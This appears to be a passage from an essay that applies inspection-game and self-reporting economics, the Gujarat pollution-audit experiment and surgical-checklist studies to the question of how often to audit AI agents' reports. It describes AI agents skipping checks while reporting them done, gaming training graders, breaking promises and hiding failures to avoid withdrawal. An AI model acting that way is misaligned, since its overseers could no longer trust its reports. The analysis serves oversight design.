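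False alarms weaken deterrence too, because they punish agents that did the work. In their economic analysis *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) show that deterrence depends on the audit rate times the penalty times (1 − the miss rate − the false-alarm rate). If audits that miss 20% of false reports also wrongly condemn 10% of true ones, the necessary audit rate in the example rises from 6.25% to about 7.1%.

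### Keeping to the announced rate

Once every agent complies, audits find no violations, so the company has a reason to stop paying for them. If it stops, agents again benefit from skipping checks. When neither side can commit to a strategy in advance, the equilibrium is for the agent to skip checks sometimes and the company to audit sometimes.

Suppose an audit costs the company 1 and catching a false report saves it 25. With *s* = 0.8, an audit is worth its cost only if more than 5% of reports are false. In equilibrium, the agent skips 5% of the time and the company audits 6.25% of the time. Doubling the penalty to 40 would halve the audit rate and save the company money, but the agent would still skip 5% of the time, because that figure depends only on the company's costs and savings.

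The inspector can solve this problem by announcing an audit rate and sticking to it. The mathematician Michael Maschler introduced this idea in the 1960s, and later writers call it inspector leadership. If an agent knows that the company will audit slightly more than 6.25% of reports, regardless of what the audits find, it does best by complying every time. Avenhaus and Okada (1992), in *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games*, also conclude that announcing the procedure in advance leads to legal behaviour under reasonable assumptions. The company should announce the rate but keep secret which reports it will audit.

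A limited budget creates a further problem, which Melvin Dresher analysed in an early inspection game with fewer inspections than periods, both fixed in number. The smallest case has two releases and one audit, which is assumed to catch any skipped scan in the release it checks. The agent wants to skip one scan, and learns after the first release whether the company has used its audit. The company loses a point if a skip goes undetected and gains a point if it is detected. Compliance is worth nothing to either side.

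If the company always audits the first release, the agent skips the second scan. The company's best plan is to audit the first release with probability 1/3. If the agent skips the first scan, it is caught a third of the time, and the company loses 1/3 of a point on average. If the agent waits for the second release, the company has already used its audit a third of the time, and the average loss is again 1/3. The company audits the first release less than half the time because an unused audit still protects the second one.

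*Recursive inspection games* (von Stengel, 2016) solves a more general version and shows that if the inspector commits to its random schedule, the other side acts legally as long as inspections remain, so the risk comes when they run out. A company can avoid running out by giving every report an independent chance of an audit, instead of using a fixed quota that the agent can count down.

### Lower penalties for admitting it

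Kaplow and Shavell mainly study what happens when people can report their own offences. In their model, someone who confesses pays a smaller but certain penalty and isn't investigated further, while someone who stays silent risks the full penalty. If the smaller penalty equals the expected value of the larger one, people confess, and the average penalty for an offence stays the same, so deterrence is unchanged. The authority also saves the cost of investigating everyone who has confessed.

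With an audit rate of 10%, *s* = 0.8 and a penalty of 20, the expected penalty for a false report is 1.6. An agent that has skipped a scan will therefore admit it if the penalty for admitting it is 1.6 or less. If 100 of 500 reports are admissions, the company has to audit 10% of the other 400, or 40 reports instead of 50. More usefully, it knows which 100 releases to scan before they go out. Kaplow and Shavell mention a similar benefit for toxic spills, where an early report can help limit the damage.

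The penalty for admitting a skipped scan can also be reduced too much. If skipping is worth 1 to an agent and admitting it carries no penalty, the agent does best by skipping every scan and saying so. In this example, the penalty for an admitted skip should be between 1 and 1.6. An agent that couldn't run the scan because the scanner was broken gained nothing by skipping it, so this argument doesn't justify penalizing it.

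In Kaplow and Shavell's model, collecting a small penalty from everyone who confesses can cost more than collecting a large one from the few who are caught. At a 10% audit rate, confessions save money only if processing each one costs less than a ninth as much as an audit. That condition should be easy to meet for an AI agent, since its confession might be one field in a form.

Even so, people often fail to confess. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount may be too small, that offenders may underestimate the risk or not know they broke a rule, and that some have good reason to think nobody will catch them. Feess and Walzl, in *Heterogeneity and Optimal Self-Reporting*, model offenders who learn their own chance of being caught only after the offence. In their simplest case, the more those chances differ, the smaller the best discount.

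Each of these explanations has a counterpart among AI agents. A main agent may not know that a subagent left files unopened, so no discount will lead it to admit this. An agent that does know may realize that an auditor is unlikely to open those files.

### What counts as a penalty for an AI agent?

The theory applies only if the party being checked stands to lose something, foresees the loss and acts to avoid it. A person or company facing a fine meets these conditions. For an AI agent, a "penalty of 20" could mean a lower score in training, withdrawal from use, or a bill for the company that operates it.

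Much the same arithmetic applies to a training penalty, but the agent doesn't need foresight for it to work. Suppose a grader audits a random share of reports and subtracts points for each false one it finds. On average, an attempt that skips the check earns its gain minus the product of the audit rate, *s* and the penalty. Training then favours honest work when the inequality holds.

Results vary widely around this average, though. At an audit rate of 6.25%, about 60% of groups of eight attempts would contain no audited attempt, and in those groups a false report that saved effort would look like a success. Some training methods also rescale the rewards within each group, which would shrink a large, rare penalty. During training, a developer has the full transcripts and can often check claims about recorded actions in every attempt, so it has less reason to rely on sampling.

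After training, a penalty doesn't change the model unless the developer retrains it on the results. Stating the audit rate in the prompt might still work, since o3's willingness to break a promise depended heavily on what it believed its grader rewarded. But that experiment, by Højmark and colleagues, varied the grader's preferences, not the chance of an audit. The models in the cheap-talk experiments barely changed their behaviour when told to maximise their own payoff, which is a reason to doubt that stating the rate would have the effect the formula predicts.

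Withdrawing an agent from use protects the overseer in a different way, by preventing the agent from repeating the offence. This works even if the agent is indifferent to its fate. Lawyers and economists call it incapacitation, and *Public Enforcement of Law* (Polinsky and Shavell, 1998) has a section on it. Threatening withdrawal is harder to recommend, because GPT-5.3-Codex's reasoning about survival in Apollo's tests suggests that a model that cared about withdrawal might respond by hiding its failures better.

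Liability for the operator fits the theory best. A contractor that must pay its client 20 times the cost of a scan for each false report can work out its expected losses, then choose a more reliable model, add a gate, or audit its own agents before the client does. The main limit is the contractor's ability to pay. Kaplow and Shavell cap the penalty at what the offender owns, and if a contractor could pay only five times the gain, the client would have to audit more than a quarter of the contractor's reports.

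A company that runs its own agent has no outside party to fine, so spot checks mainly help it decide when to retrain, replace or restrict the agent.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best field evidence on random re-checks comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 industrial plants that had to send the state regulator a yearly pollution audit. Each plant normally chose and paid its own auditor, much as an AI developer chooses the outside testers for its system card.

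Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had apparently stopped taking all the measurements.

For about half the plants, the researchers made four changes:

1. They assigned an auditor at random, so the plant couldn't shop for a lenient one.
2. They paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
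3. Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20% of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks. Everyone knew the 20% figure.
4. In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings matched the re-checks.

The researchers also sent engineers to some of the plants under the old system to repeat the measurements, without warning the auditors. At those plants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the re-checks exceeded it. The invented figures clustered just below the limit, with 73% of the reported particle readings between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the re-checks.

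The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the reformed plants, so the improvement didn't come only from hiring better auditors. Average pollution at the reformed plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants.

The experiment can't show how much of this was due to the re-checks, because all four changes were introduced together, but two results offer hints. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when auditors' pay began to depend on accuracy. Auditors whose work had recently been re-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, where nobody had told them to expect a re-check.

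Pay for accuracy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking and analysing the samples properly added about 26,000 rupees to the cost of an audit, but the least accurate auditors earned only 17,500 rupees less than the most accurate, so an auditor who cared only about that difference in pay would still have invented the figures. Auditors may also have feared losing their licences, and under the new system a plant could no longer reward them for a favourable result. For AI, this suggests that an overseer should both re-check the evaluator's work and change who hires and pays the evaluator.

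### Surgical checklists

Auditors in Gujarat had a financial reason to misreport, but checks can fall far short even without one, as operating theatres show. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, which the team should go through together before anaesthesia, before the first cut and after closing the wound.

*Implementing a surgical checklist* (Levy, Senter and Hawkins, 2012) examined checklist use at a children's hospital. According to *Compliance and Surgical Team Perceptions of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist* (Wangoo, Ray and Ho, 2016), a review of 26 studies, observers watched 142 operations and saw teams start the checklist in 95% of them, but completeness was only 31%. Teams confirmed the patient's identity in 96% of cases but identified the members of the team in only 10%. A record stating that the checklist took place would have been true for almost every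 operation, but it would not have shown most of what was missing.

Paperwork can also be wrong about individual items. Wangoo and colleagues describe another study in which checklists appeared 85% complete but were found to be only 54% accurate by direct observation. An auditor who only read the forms would have had an *s* close to zero for these faults, and no number of extra audits would have made up for it. An auditor who reads an AI agent's final report but not the transcript has the same problem.

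Levy and colleagues blamed poor implementation, and Wangoo and colleagues cited confusion over roles and a lack of training. Penalties do little to fix these problems. ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, describes a children's hospital that raised adherence from 30% to 96% of operations in two years. The hospital adapted the checklist to its own needs, clarified what each item meant and standardised how teams carried it out. Before the changes, staff expected the surgeon to lead the checklist, but nobody had specified the surgeon's role.

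An easier check also needs less auditing, because an agent gains less by skipping it. If splitting a long review among subagents cut that gain from 1 to 0.25, the audit rate needed in the earlier example would fall from 6.25% to about 1.6%.
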